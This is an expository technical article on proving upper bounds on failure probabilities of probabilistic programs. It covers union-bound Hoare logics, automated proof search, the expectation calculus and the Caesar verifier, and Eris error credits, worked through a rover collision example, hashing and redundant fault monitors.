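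The same step works at a junction. "Draw the obstacle and find one" has bound 0.2 and "fail to stop for it" has bound 0.0011, so the product is 0.00022, a fifth of the figure from aHL's conditional rule. The algebra thus keeps the 0.2 bound that the conditional rule discards, as long as the verifier treats each possible path through the program separately.

Algebraic proofs may also be easier to automate. A known procedure decides whether two programs in the underlying algebra are equivalent, in almost linear time when the number of tests is fixed. Gomes and colleagues leave open whether a similar procedure can decide statements of the form c ◁ β. Proving lower bounds on success or failure is also an open problem, since ◁ expresses only upper bounds.

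### Finding the proofs automatically

In all these systems, someone has to choose a condition for every random draw and an invariant for every loop. Smith and colleagues built a tool that looks for both. It works on traces. A trace is the list of statements along one path through the program, including the outcome of each test.

The tool picks a trace that its proof does not yet cover and tries to show that this trace violates the postcondition with probability at most β. For each random draw, it has a family of conditions it can assume. After a coin toss, it can assume heads, tails or nothing. For Laplace noise, the condition fails with an unknown probability f and has a tolerance that depends on ln(1/f). The tool tries simple expressions for f, shortest first. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether the postcondition follows and whether the failure probabilities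 along the trace add up to at most β. For Report-noisy-max, the tool finds f = β/|R| on its fourth attempt.

A successful check shows that the trace is safe but does not give the conditions that must hold at each point along it. The tool finds these conditions by Craig interpolation. At each point it computes a formula that follows from the steps before, is sufficient for the steps after, and uses only variables that the two parts share. The result is a chain of points, each labelled with a condition and a failure bound.

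Such a chain can cover more than one trace. Suppose the trace goes through the loop of Report-noisy-max once, with the labels "the first i scores are accurate" and "failure bound i × β/|R|". These labels are true again at the start of the next iteration, with i larger by 1, so the tool adds an arrow back to the start of the loop, and the same labels cover any number of iterations. The tool also merges the two branches of a conditional if the labels before the split are identical, and keeps the larger bound. Smith and colleagues call the resulting graph a failure automaton. The search ends once a set of these graphs covers every trace of the program and their final bounds add up to no more than β.

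The tool proved accuracy bounds for six privacy algorithms:

| Algorithm | What it returns | Conditions tried | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | a private yes-or-no answer, sometimes replaced by a coin toss | 162 | 2 |
| Noisy sum | the sum of many noisy answers | 5 | 98 |
| Report-noisy-max | the candidate with the highest noisy score | 4 | 33 |
| Exponential mechanism | the same, with noise that only raises scores | 3 | 27 |
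| Above Threshold | the first query that appears to exceed a threshold | 22 | 23 |
| Numeric Sparse Vector | that query and a noisy answer to it | 941 | 97 |

The time depends little on the number of attempts. The noisy sum took longest because the solver had to work through about 5,500 facts about multiplication, division and logarithms. The choice of noise affects the result. The exponential mechanism's noise cannot lower a score, so only one side can be wrong, and the bound is (2/ε) ln(2|R|/β). In the example with 1,000 diseases, this is about 21 instead of 39.6.

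These proofs hold for any number of queries and any ε, because the tool works with symbols instead of fixed values. Smith and colleagues used this in a study of unreliable hardware, where each operation of a video encoder's search routine fails with a probability of one in ten million. The tool found the failure bound

0.0000014 × number of blocks × block height × block width.

For 20 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the failure bound is 0.007168, so the routine runs without any fault with probability at least 0.992832. Rely, an earlier system that assumes independent failures, computed 0.994885. Independence explains very little of the difference, since assuming it would lower the failure bound only to about 0.00714. More likely, the two analyses count different numbers of operations per pixel. A designer can also use the formula to see that 25 blocks would still meet a reliability target of 0.99.

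All six algorithms are short. The search would become harder on larger programs because the number of combinations to try grows rapidly with the number of random draws. The tool may also keep proving one trace after another without finding labels that carry over to the next iteration, though in the experiments, traces with at most one pass through each loop were enough.

With loops, the failure bound at each point may depend only on variables that randomness does not affect, such as a counter. If a random value decides when a loop stops, the programmer must first rewrite the loop to have a fixed maximum number of iterations and a test inside. Smith and colleagues show that, for loops in this form, their graphs can represent any aHL proof that does not use the rule for combining alternative preconditions. This guarantees that a suitable set of labels exists, but not that the search will find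 it.

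## Making the failure bound depend on the program's state

An aHL triple has one failure bound for all states that satisfy its precondition. For the rover, this means counting 0.0011 at every junction, even the clear ones. The expectation calculus replaces the single number with a function that gives each state its own failure probability. Dexter Kozen introduced the idea in the early 1980s, long before aHL, and Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed it in their 2005 book *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*.

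McIver and Morgan introduced the word "expectation" for a function from states to non-negative numbers. They required its values to stay below some fixed limit, but later work drops this restriction. Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2019), in *Aiming Low Is Harder*, warn that the name can mislead, because an expectation is not an expected value. It is the quantity to be averaged over the program's final states. For failure probabilities, that quantity is 1 in a failed state and 0 in any other. For the rover, it is [crashed], where the square brackets turn a condition into 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The average of [crashed] over the final states is the probability of a collision.

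The weakest preexpectation wp(S, f) is the function whose value at a state s is the average of f over the final states when program S starts in s. As in aHL, runs that never end contribute zero to this average. An aHL triple {P} S {Q} with failure bound β means that wp(S, [not Q]) is at most β at every state satisfying P.

### Working backwards through the program

Each rule takes a function f that applies after a statement and computes the function that applies before it.

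| Statement | Function before the statement |
|---|---|
| x := e | f, with e in place of x |
| S₁ with probability p, otherwise S₂ | p × wp(S₁, f) + (1 − p) × wp(S₂, f) |
| if b then S₁, else S₂ | wp(S₁, f) in states where b is true, wp(S₂, f) in the others |
| S₁; S₂ | wp(S₁, wp(S₂, f)) |

A random draw therefore produces a weighted average, and a conditional keeps a separate value for each branch. The verifier works backwards because, under the sequence rule, it needs the function between S₁ and S₂ before it can deal with S₁.

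The program that tosses two coins and fails unless both land heads shows the difference from aHL. After both tosses, f is 0 for two heads and 1 otherwise. Before the second toss, the failure probability is 0.5 if the first coin landed heads and 1 if it landed tails. Before the first toss, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which is exact, whereas the sum in aHL was 1. In the other small program, where a coin toss sets the error probability to p or p/2, the weighted average is 0.75p, also exact, while aHL's conditional rule gives p.

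On programs without loops, the calculus loses no precision because every rule in the table is an equation. For a sequence, the equation holds because the probability of getting from s to t is a weighted sum over the intermediate states u. When this sum is multiplied by f(t) and added up over all t, the terms for each u add up to the probability of reaching u times wp(S₂, f) at u. The total is therefore the average of wp(S₂, f) over the states that S₁ produces, so each intermediate state contributes its own failure probability, weighted by how likely it is.

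The union bound is still useful here because [A or B] is at most [A] + [B] at every state, and averaging preserves both the inequality and the sum. A verifier can therefore add failure probabilities wherever the exact function becomes unwieldy. The second of the two logics in *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* allows a mixture, bounding the average of a quantity by a function of the starting state plus a fixed error δ.

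A drawback is that each quantity needs its own calculation. Barthe and colleagues point out that this makes properties involving several probabilities or averages cumbersome to verify, and they prefer conditions on whole distributions for these.

### The rover with obstacles weighted by their probability

For the rover, f is [crashed]. Once `crashed` is true it stays true, so those states always have the value 1. For a rover that has not crashed, working backwards through one junction gives:

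- Before the line that sets `crashed`: 1 if `missed` or `brakesFailed` is true, otherwise 0.
- Before the draw for the brakes: 1 if `missed` is true, otherwise 0.0001.
- Before the draw for the camera: 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0010999.
- Before the test for an obstacle: 0.0010999 if there is one, otherwise 0.
- Before the draw for the obstacle: 0.2 × 0.0010999 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.00021998.

The camera and brake probabilities in the program are upper limits. Using them is safe because a higher probability of either failure can only raise the result. The calculation also doesn't assume that the two failures are independent, because the brakes' bound applies state by state.

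Rounding 0.0010999 up to 0.0011 and adding over the route gives

100 × 0.2 × 0.0011 = 0.022,

a fifth of the plain sum. Nearly all of the gain comes from the weighting. Calculating the probability of at least one collision exactly, instead of adding over the junctions, lowers 0.022 only to 0.0218. Without the weighting, Xie's sharper rule for sequences could reduce 0.11 only to 0.104.

The weighting also relaxes the targets for suppliers. With the plain sum, the two failure bounds at a junction had to add up to at most 0.0001 to keep the collision probability below 0.01. With the weighting, they can add up to as much as 0.0005.

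The plain sum holds however common obstacles are, but the smaller total of 0.022 requires the probability of an obstacle to be at most 0.2 at each junction, whatever happened earlier. If that probability is 0.3, the bound rises to 0.033. The camera's 0.001 bound must also hold in every state, not just on average over all images.

### Loops

A verifier could apply the rules to the rover's 100 junctions one after another, but many loops have no fixed number of iterations. Suppose the rover ends its route by docking at a charger:

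```
status := trying
while status = trying:
    with probability 0.70: status := docked
    with probability 0.01: status := damaged
    otherwise:             leave status unchanged
```

aHL's loop rule does not apply, because no number k limits the attempts. Let y be the probability that a rover that is still trying ends up damaged. It is damaged on the next attempt with probability 0.01, and with probability 0.29 it is back where it started. So

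y = 0.01 + 0.29y,

which gives y = 0.01/0.71, or about 0.01408.

The general version uses a function Φ that adds one iteration to the front of the loop. If the function Y gives the failure probability at the start of the next iteration, then Φ(Y) equals f in states where the loop has ended and wp(body, Y) in states where it continues. The loop's true failure probability is the smallest fixed point of Φ, meaning the smallest function that Φ leaves unchanged. For example, in a loop that runs forever without changing the state, Φ(Y) = Y, so every function is a fixed point. The smallest is 0, which is correct because the loop never reaches a failed final state.

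For the docking loop, starting from 0 and applying Φ repeatedly gives 0.01, 0.0129, 0.013741 and so on. These are the probabilities of damage within one, two and three attempts. They approach 0.01408 from below, so stopping early gives only a lower bound, but a safety argument needs an upper bound.

Park induction is the rule for upper bounds. The verifier proposes a function I and checks that Φ(I) ≤ I at every state, meaning that one more iteration does not increase I on average. If so, the true failure probability is at most I everywhere. For the docking loop, the guess 0.015 passes because 0.01 + 0.29 × 0.015 = 0.01435, which is below 0.015. The guess 0.014 fails because the same calculation gives 0.01406, which is above 0.014. The true value is also above 0.014.

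The rule works because Φ preserves order. Since 0 ≤ I, it follows that Φ(0) ≤ Φ(I) ≤ I. Applying Φ again gives Φ(Φ(0)) ≤ Φ(I) ≤ I, and so on. Every term in the rising sequence is at most I, so the limit is too. As *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) notes, the rule does not require the loop to terminate or the quantity to be bounded.

For the rover's route, let n be the number of junctions left, and let I be 1 after a crash and 0.00022 × n otherwise. At the next junction the rover crashes with probability at most 0.00022, and otherwise has n − 1 junctions left. The average of I after the junction is therefore at most 0.00022 + 0.00022 × (n − 1) = 0.00022 × n. This one check covers routes of any length, and for 100 junctions I is 0.022.

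A single check can also take much less work than repeated iteration. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) illustrates this with a program that treats a patient until the estimated probability of illness is low enough. The relevant probability is the chance that the patient is still ill when released.

Reversing the inequality does not give a sound rule for lower bounds. In the loop that does nothing, the guess I = 1 satisfies I ≤ Φ(I), but the true value is 0. Hark and colleagues add conditions under which the reversed rule is sound. Lower bounds matter when a run that never ends counts as a failure, because the verifier must then show that success is likely enough. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a routine that walks through a list and, at each element,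 gets stuck forever with probability 0.5. It finishes a list of ten elements with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, even though the probability of a wrong final state could be 0.

One way around the difficulty is to bound the probability that the loop either succeeds or never ends, and then prove separately that it ends with probability 1. The reversed rule is sound for this combined probability. Each attempt ends the docking loop with probability 0.71, so the loop runs forever with probability 0. The rover therefore docks undamaged with probability at least 0.985.

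### What a person supplies and what Caesar checks

The user has to supply the program, the quantity f, the claimed bound and a function I for each loop. Caesar, an open-source verifier, then automatically applies the rules backwards and passes the resulting inequalities to Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetical formulas. Caesar reports that the program is verified, that it is not, or that the solver could not decide. When a check fails, Caesar can often show a state where the inequality is false, which helps the user correct I. It also warns about unsound combinations of rules, such as using Park induction to prove a lower bound on a success probability.

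Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, use a protocol that sends packets over a noisy channel and gives up if one packet fails too many times in a row. The bound on the probability of giving up is

1 − (1 − 0.01^maxTries)^packets.

For 1,000 packets with three tries each, the formula gives 0.0009995, barely less than the plain sum of 0.001. Its advantage here is that it covers any number of packets and tries.

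Such formulas are also harder for the solver, because the user has to define powers for Caesar through axioms, and Z3 may then fail to reach an answer. If the program and all the functions are linear, the checks are decidable. Schröer and colleagues report that verification is almost instant for most of their test cases, but they give no broad comparison with other tools because the field has no stable set of benchmarks. For programs with finitely many states, Caesar can also use the model checker Storm, which computes the values numerically and needs no I.

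Finding I is still the hard part, and several groups are trying to automate it. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) starts from a polynomial with unknown coefficients and turns the conditions on it into an optimization problem, which a solver uses to choose the coefficients that give the best bound. For the rover, the polynomial could be a × n, and the smallest coefficient that passes the check is a = 0.00022. The method finds a bound only if a polynomial of the chosen form can express one. Haase, Batz and colleagues also work on finding these functions automatically in *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (2026), and Caesar's developers plan to try language models for the task.

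*Quantitative Separation Logic* (2018) shows that the same upper-bound rule works for programs that manipulate pointers. Error credits use the same averaging inside a separation logic.

### Continuous distributions and conditioning

Obstacles can appear at any distance, and a camera may miss distant ones more often. If a program draws a number from a continuous range, the weighted average becomes an integral, which a solver often cannot compute exactly. In *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs*, Batz, Katoen and colleagues (2025) replace the integral with an upper estimate. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into N equal intervals, take the highest value of the function being integrated in each interval, and average those values. In Caesar, this is equivalent to choosing an interval at random and then assuming the worst possible value within it.

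Suppose the camera's supplier guarantees a miss probability of at most 0.001 × d for an obstacle at distance d, where d is a fraction of the camera's range and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With ten strips, the estimate for the average miss probability is 0.00055, close to the exact 0.0005 and well below the worst case of 0.001. The bound for the whole route falls to 100 × 0.2 × (0.00055 + 0.0001) = 0.013.

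Replacing a random number with its average simplifies a program but can give a false bound. One test program from Batz and colleagues picks random points in a square and counts those inside a quarter circle, about 78.5% of them on average. The average point lies inside the quarter circle, so the simplified program would count every point. In other programs, the replacement could produce an underestimate that hides failures.

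They tested this program and another that sums random numbers between 0 and 1. Both repeat for any number of rounds. The table gives the smallest upper bound per round that Caesar could verify.

| Strips | Points in the circle (true value 0.785) | Time in seconds | Sum of random numbers (true value 0.5) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.03 | 0.750 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.02 |
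| 8 | 0.875 | 0.38 | 0.565 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.837 | 10.05 | 0.532 | 2.15 |
| 32 | none | over 180 | none | over 180 |

With 16 strips the bounds are about 6 or 7% too high, and using 32 exceeds the time limit. An error of that size would hardly matter for the rover, where weighting by obstacles reduced the total by 80%. But these programs are very short, and both the loop functions and the bounds were found by hand.

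Under mild conditions, the estimates for programs without loops approach the exact value as the strips become narrower, but the estimates for programs with loops may not. Batz and colleagues describe a program that draws a random number between 0 and 1 and searches for a fraction equal to it. The search succeeds with probability 0, because almost every number in the range is irrational. But every strip contains fractions, so the upper estimate is 1 no matter how narrow the strips are.

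The method also handles conditioning, which restricts attention to runs that pass some check, such as a sensor's self-test. The failure probability among those runs is the probability of passing and then failing, divided by the probability of passing. An upper bound on this ratio needs an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator, and the result can be very loose. In one case study, Batz and colleagues analyze a program that adds up M random numbers and keeps only runs in which each number is at most 1/2. The true average of the sum is M/4, and the bound they verify is 1.5M/(8 × 0.5^M). This gives 0.375 instead of 0.25 for one number, and 1,920 instead of 2.5 for ten, because their bound on the numerator does not shrink as the program discards more runs.

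Native support covers only uniform distributions. A transformation provides some others, such as triangular distributions, but normal distributions and the Laplace noise used in the privacy algorithms fall outside the class for which the checks are decidable.

### What relative completeness promises

Even with a perfect solver, a proof could fail because the tool's notation cannot express the required function. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2020), in *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, show how to avoid this for programs with discrete random choices. Their language has arithmetic on non-negative rational numbers, conditions in brackets, sums, and operators for the least upper bound and greatest lower bound of an expression over all values of a variable. These operators let it express irrational numbers such as √2, which is the least upper bound of all x with x ×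 x < 2. Irrational numbers are needed because even a program that uses only fair coins can terminate with an irrational probability.

By the theorem, if the language can express f, it can also express wp(S, f) for every program S, including programs with loops. A loop's exact failure probability is a fixed point of Φ, so it always passes the check in Park induction. Every true upper bound therefore has a proof whose loop functions the language can express. The completeness is called "relative" because these proofs still depend on proving inequalities between expressions in the language. Ordinary Hoare logic is complete in the same sense.

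No algorithm can decide all these inequalities, so the theorem does not make verification automatic. It also does not give a practical way to find I, because the expressions in the proof encode whole runs of the program as single numbers and are far more complicated than a function such as 0.00022 × n.

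## Spending error credits across modules and repeated operations

The expectation calculus carries a function backwards through a program, and that function can depend on any variable in the program. If the program uses a library, its failure bound may depend on variables inside the library, which the programmer then has to know about. Eris, the logic of Aguirre and colleagues, uses the same averages but treats a permitted probability of failure as a resource in the proof. The verifier starts with a budget of error credits and can split it, pass part of it to a function, or store part of it in a data structure for later. Eris covers programs that allocate memory, call themselves, and take other functions as inputs.

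### Credits and their rules

Eris is a separation logic, a kind of Hoare logic whose conditions also describe ownership. The basic condition ℓ ↦ v means that memory location ℓ contains the value v and that whoever holds the condition may change that value. The condition P * Q means that P and Q hold for separate resources. Nobody can own the same location twice, so ℓ ↦ v * ℓ ↦ v is false. The frame rule says that if {P} S {Q} holds, then so does {P * R} S {Q * R} for any R, because S uses only the resources in P, and R describes separate ones.

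An error credit is another resource of this kind. The condition ↯(ε), read "up to ε", is permission to fail with probability ε. It has three rules:

- Holding ↯(ε₁ + ε₂) is the same as holding ↯(ε₁) * ↯(ε₂), so the verifier can split credits and join them again.
- The verifier can throw credits away.
- From ↯(1), the verifier can prove anything, even a false statement.

The third rule is sound because every program fails with probability at most 1. The verifier also uses it to spend credits. If a random draw comes out badly and the verifier holds a full credit in that case, that case needs no further proof. No rule copies credits. If one did, the verifier could turn ↯(0.5) into ↯(1) and prove a failure bound of 0.5 for every program.

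These rules imply that the error bounds of sequential steps add up. Suppose S₁ needs ε₁ credits and S₂ needs ε₂. The verifier starts with ε₁ + ε₂ credits and splits them, spends ε₁ on S₁ while keeping ε₂ with the frame rule, and then spends ε₂ on S₂. This derives aHL's sequence rule, so Eris doesn't need it as a separate rule.

Random draws have a rule of their own. The instruction rand N returns one of the whole numbers from 0 to N, each with probability 1/(N + 1). For each possible result n, the verifier chooses an amount of credit E(n). If the average of these amounts is ε, then

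{↯(ε)} rand N {n. ↯(E(n))},

where "n." gives the result a name. The verifier can therefore move credits from outcomes that don't need them to outcomes that do, as long as the average stays the same. To rule out k of the N + 1 results, the verifier puts one full credit on each of them and none on the others, which costs k/(N + 1). aHL's sampling rule allows the same step. What aHL lacks is the option of leaving a result with some amount between 0 and 1, to be spent later.

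Aguirre and colleagues prove that if {↯(ε)} S {Q} is provable and Q is an ordinary condition on the result, then S returns a result that violates Q with probability at most ε. The probability that S crashes is also at most ε. Runs that never end count as failures only in a second version of the logic, for total correctness. Credits exist only in the proof, so the program needs no changes. The proofs are machine-checked in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Later, *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) uses error credits for concurrent programs, and *Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* uses them to compare two programs.

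### An example with bounds of 1/4 and 1/2

Aguirre and colleagues use a small program to show how a proof distributes credits between outcomes. The postcondition is that the result is true:

```
n := rand 3
if n is 0 or 1:
    return true
otherwise:
    k := rand 1
    if n + k = 2: return true
    if n + k = 3: return false
    if n + k = 4: loop forever
```

The program reaches the second draw with probability 1/2. If n = 2, the result is false when k = 1, and if n = 3, it is false when k = 0. Either way, the second part fails with probability 1/2, so the whole program fails with probability 1/4.

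In aHL, the verifier has to choose one condition on n after the first draw and one failure bound for the rest of the program. There are two sensible choices:

- Assume nothing about n. The draw then adds 0. The first branch has bound 0 and the second has bound 1/2, so the conditional rule gives 1/2. The total is 0 + 1/2 = 1/2.
- Assume that n is 0 or 1. This is false with probability 1/2, so the draw adds 1/2. The program can no longer reach the second branch, so the rest adds 0. The total is again 1/2.

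Ruling out only n = 3 is worse, because the draw adds 1/4 and the second branch still adds 1/2. Xie's sharper sequence rule doesn't help with either of the two choices above, because in each one of them, one of the bounds it combines is 0.

With credits, the verifier can begin with the second part and show that it needs ↯(1/2). If n = 2, the half credit pays for ruling out k = 1, and if n = 3, it pays for ruling out k = 0. For the first draw, the verifier then chooses E(0) = E(1) = 0 and E(2) = E(3) = 1/2. The average is

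(0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 1/4,

so ↯(1/4) is enough for the whole program. The proof about the second part doesn't depend on how likely the program is to reach it, so it would still be valid if n came from somewhere else.

For the rover, error credits give the same total as the expectation calculus, 0.022. At each junction, the verifier assigns 0.0011 credits to the outcome "obstacle", to cover possible failures of the camera and the brakes, and none to "clear".

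### Functions with different prices for different inputs

Credits have an advantage over the calculus when different people write and verify different parts of a program. For example, a library routine might apply a function f to every element of a list. Its usual specification contains no probabilities. It requires that P(x) holds for every x in the list, and that calling f on an x that satisfies P(x) makes Q(x) hold. Afterwards, Q(x) holds for every x.

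P can be any condition, including one that contains credits. If the verifier chooses P(x) = R(x) * ↯(E(x)), the specification covers a function that fails with probability E(x) on input x, without a new proof of the library routine. According to Aguirre and colleagues, the earlier union-bound logic for higher-order programs cannot do this, because its failure bound belongs to the triple and cannot appear inside a precondition.

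Suppose the rover's patrol consists of 49 turns, which each fail with probability 0.0001, and one ditch crossing, which fails with probability 0.002. Multiplying the number of manoeuvres by the largest failure bound gives a bound of 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 for the whole patrol. With error credits, each manoeuvre uses only as much credit as its own failure bound, so the total is 49 × 0.0001 + 0.002 = 0.0069.

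The length of the list can be random too. If a program draws a length n uniformly between 0 and K and each element requires ε credits, the verifier sets E(n) = n × ε for the draw. The average of E(n) is ε × K/2, half of what the longest list would require.

### A constant price for a changing risk

A hash function turns a piece of data into a number from a fixed range, which serves as a short identifier. Two different inputs collide when they get the same number, and many programs rely on this not happening. Aguirre and colleagues verify an idealized hash function that draws a random number for each new input and stores it in a table. When an input is repeated, the function looks up the stored number, which adds no risk of collision. If the table already holds s different numbers out of M possible ones, a new input collides with probability s/M.

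Suppose M is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and a program hashes 1,000 different inputs. The last one collides with probability 999/M, about 0.00095. If the verifier charges this worst rate every time, the total is about 0.95, which is close to useless. Adding up the actual rates gives

(0 + 1 + … + 999)/M = 499,500/1,048,576 ≈ 0.48.

The second total requires a different amount of error credit for each call, depending on how many inputs the whole program has already hashed. A programmer who uses the hash function in one part of a large program may be unable to find out that number, particularly if parts of the program run concurrently.

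Amortization solves this problem. Accountants amortize an expense by spreading it over many periods, and algorithm designers do the same with running time. Aguirre and colleagues apply the idea to errors. They fix a maximum number of new inputs, MAX, and charge the average rate for each:

(MAX − 1)/(2M).

For 1,000 inputs, each call supplies about 0.000476 credits. Early calls need fewer, and the hash module keeps the surplus in a reserve. Later calls need more, and the reserve covers the difference. After s new inputs, the reserve contains s × (MAX − s)/(2M) credits.

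| New input | Actual cost | Price paid | Reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.000476 | 0.0005 |
| 250th | 0.000237 | 0.000476 | 0.0894 |
| 500th | 0.000476 | 0.000476 | 0.1192 |
| 750th | 0.000714 | 0.000476 | 0.0894 |
| 1,000th | 0.000953 | 0.000476 | 0 |

The reserve is part of a condition H, which means roughly "the hash function works and has had no collisions". The module's author defines H and proves that every call preserves it. A client receives H, passes it to the next call along with the fixed number of credits, and gets it back, without using its definition. The author can change how the reserve works without affecting any client's proof, as long as the number of credits per call stays the same. The client still has to show that the whole program stays within MAX.

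One such client is a Merkle tree, a data structure that lets someone check whether a stored item is genuine by recomputing a short chain of hashes. A forged item can pass the check only if some hash collides. Since each hash uses a constant 0.000476 error credits, a check that computes eight hashes uses 8 × 0.000476, or about 0.004, however many hashes the rest of the program has computed. Aguirre and colleagues use the tree as a module in a storage system that detects corrupted data.

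They also remove the limit MAX by using a hash function that doubles both its range and its threshold whenever the number of stored entries reaches that threshold. If the range starts at V₀ and the threshold at R₀, each new input uses 3R₀/(4V₀) error credits, however many inputs came before it. With V₀ = 2²⁰ and R₀ = 1,000, this is about 0.0007 per input. The total passes 1 after about 1,400 new inputs, so a program that needs more has to start with a larger range.

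A reserve of error credits can also cover an occasional step that needs many of them. Another of their examples is a growing list in unreliable memory, where each write fails with probability ε. Most additions take one write, but when the current block of r places is full, extending it requires r × ε in credits. Allotting 3ε to every addition is enough, with ε spent on the write and 2ε added to the reserve. After the block has doubled to r places, r/2 of them are free, so filling them saves r/2 × 2ε = r × ε, exactly the amount the next extension requires.

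The constant price does sacrifice some precision. The exact probability that 1,000 inputs produce a collision is

1 − (1 − 1/M)(1 − 2/M) … (1 − 999/M) ≈ 0.38,

compared with 0.48 for the sum. The sampling rule can also give the exact figure. Let F(s) be the probability of a collision later in the run, given that the first s inputs produced none. Before the next draw, the verifier holds F(s), and puts one full credit on each of the s numbers already in use and F(s + 1) on all the others. The average is

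s/M + (1 − s/M) × F(s + 1) = F(s),

as the rule requires, and F(0) is 0.38. But this proof needs all the credit for the rest of the run to be available at every draw. The hash module has only its reserve and the price of the current call, because the client keeps the rest.

### Loops without a limit

In the docking loop, each attempt damages the rover with probability 0.01 and leads to another attempt with probability 0.29. In the ordinary version of Eris, the verifier may assume that a triple holds for the next attempt while proving it for the current one. If each attempt starts with c credits, the verifier needs a full credit if the rover is damaged, none if it docks, and c if it tries again. The condition is

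0.01 × 1 + 0.29 × c ≤ c,

the same inequality as in Park induction, so the smallest valid c is again 0.01/0.71.

In the total-correctness version, this assumption would be unsound, because a verifier could use it to prove that a loop that only repeats itself eventually ends. Aguirre and colleagues replace it with induction by error amplification. The verifier starts with slightly more credit than necessary and assigns all the leftover credit to the outcome "try again". If the rover starts with 0.015 credits, 0.01 covers the damage, and the remaining 0.005 becomes 0.005/0.29, or about 0.017, if the rover has to try again. Further failed attempts raise the credit to 0.025, 0.052, 0.144, 0.460 and then 1.55. By the sixth failed attempt, the verifier has more than one full credit and can stop.

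The surplus grows by a factor of 1/0.29, about 3.4, with each failed attempt, so any starting amount above 0.01/0.71 eventually reaches 1. Aguirre and colleagues prove that if every amount above ε is enough, ε itself is a valid bound. The rover therefore docks undamaged with probability at least 1 − 0.01/0.71, or about 0.986, and this bound is exact. The same method proves that a program terminates with probability 1 when any positive amount of credit is enough.

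### Every true bound has a proof

In all these examples, the bound proved with credits could match the exact failure probability. Hostert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Completeness of Iris-Based Program Logics* that this is true in general for programs that don't allocate new memory. If such a program has probability at least 1 − ε of finishing with a result that satisfies Q, the total-correctness version of Eris can prove this from ↯(ε) and a description of what is in memory. They also prove a completeness result for the ordinary version.

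Let pₙ be the probability that the program finishes successfully within n steps. The proof first shows by induction on n that 1 − pₙ credits are enough.

- For n = 0, either the program has already finished successfully, so it needs no credit, or p₀ = 0. In the second case the verifier holds a full credit, which proves anything.
- If the next step involves no randomness, the program moves to a single new state with one step fewer to go. Its probability of success is the same, so the credit is the right amount for the new state.
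- If the next step is a random draw, the failure probability before the draw is the average of the failure probabilities after it. The verifier chooses these as the amounts E(n) in the sampling rule, and every outcome then has exactly the credit it needs.

A program such as the docking loop may need any number of steps, so pₙ may approach the true probability of success without reaching it. The last part of the proof therefore uses a rule that Hostert and colleagues call "thin air". To prove a bound of ε, the verifier may assume slightly more than ε credits, as long as the proof works however small the extra amount is. With any extra amount, some finite number of steps is enough. The rule comes from a later version of Eris for concurrent programs, not the original.

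The exception for memory allocation comes from the proof rule for allocation, not from probability. In Eris's language, a program that requests new memory always gets the same address if it runs again from the same state. The rule guarantees only that the address is unused, so it cannot be used to prove facts that depend on which address the program gets.

For the programs the theorem covers, a bound that is too high therefore comes from the premises or the verifier's choice of proof, never from the rules. The hash function's bound of 0.48 comes from choosing to use the same number of credits for every call. For the rover, if every component fails exactly as often as its guarantee permits, the probability of a collision is about 0.0218. No sound logic can prove a smaller bound without a stronger guarantee, even if the real camera is much better than its supplier promises.

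Hostert and colleagues point out that completeness concerns a single proof about a whole program. It doesn't show that each module has a specification that is both precise and convenient for its clients. The theorem is also relative, like the one for the expectation calculus, because it assumes that the verifier can prove the mathematical statements that come up.

The program must also be complete. *Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program draws a secret number from N + 1 possibilities and an unknown piece of code tries to guess it. If the code guesses first, the verifier can spend 1/(N + 1) credits to rule out the guessed number when the program draws the secret. If the program draws first, the code still can't see the secret, so a correct guess is no more likely. But the verifier doesn't yet know which number to rule out when the draw happens. Li and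 colleagues know of no way to prove the bound in this case with Eris's standard rules.

A proof may be hard to write down even when it is certain to exist. Suppose a program tosses 1,000 fair coins and fails if more than 600 land heads. An exact proof has to specify how much credit to hold after any number of tosses and heads, which requires a formula for the probability of ending with more than 600 heads from each of those points. On paper, a mathematician would get a good bound in a few lines by using the independence of the tosses. Aguirre and colleagues suggest adding ideas from logics of independence to Eris to support this kind of argument.

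## Using independence and redundancy

On the rover, a single camera miss or brake failure is enough to cause a collision. Engineers avoid such designs where they can by adding backups, so that harm occurs only if several components fail at once. Suppose three monitors watch for the same fault, each misses it with probability 0.01, and harm follows only if all three miss. The sum, 0.03, is a valid bound on the probability of harm, because the monitors can't all miss unless at least one does. But this bound is three times the bound for a single monitor and grows with every monitor the engineer adds. Addition is the wrong operation here because it bounds the probability that at least one monitor misses, while harm requires all of them to miss.

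### All three monitors, or two out of three

A verifier who knows nothing about how the misses are related can still use a bound of 0.01. Whenever all three monitors miss, any given one of them misses, so the joint miss can't be more likely than a single one. No smaller bound is possible, since the monitors might always miss together. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

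Some systems instead take a majority vote, which fails when at least two of the three monitors miss. The average number of misses per run is 0.03, whether or not the misses are independent. If the vote fails with probability p, the runs where it fails contribute at least 2p to that average, so p is at most 0.03/2 = 0.015. The vote reaches this bound if each of the three possible pairs misses together with probability 0.005, always on different runs. Each monitor then misses with probability 0.01, but the vote fails with probability 0.015. Without independence, a majority vote may therefore be less reliable than a single monitor.

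With independence, there are three ways for exactly two monitors to miss and one way for all three to miss, so the vote fails with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

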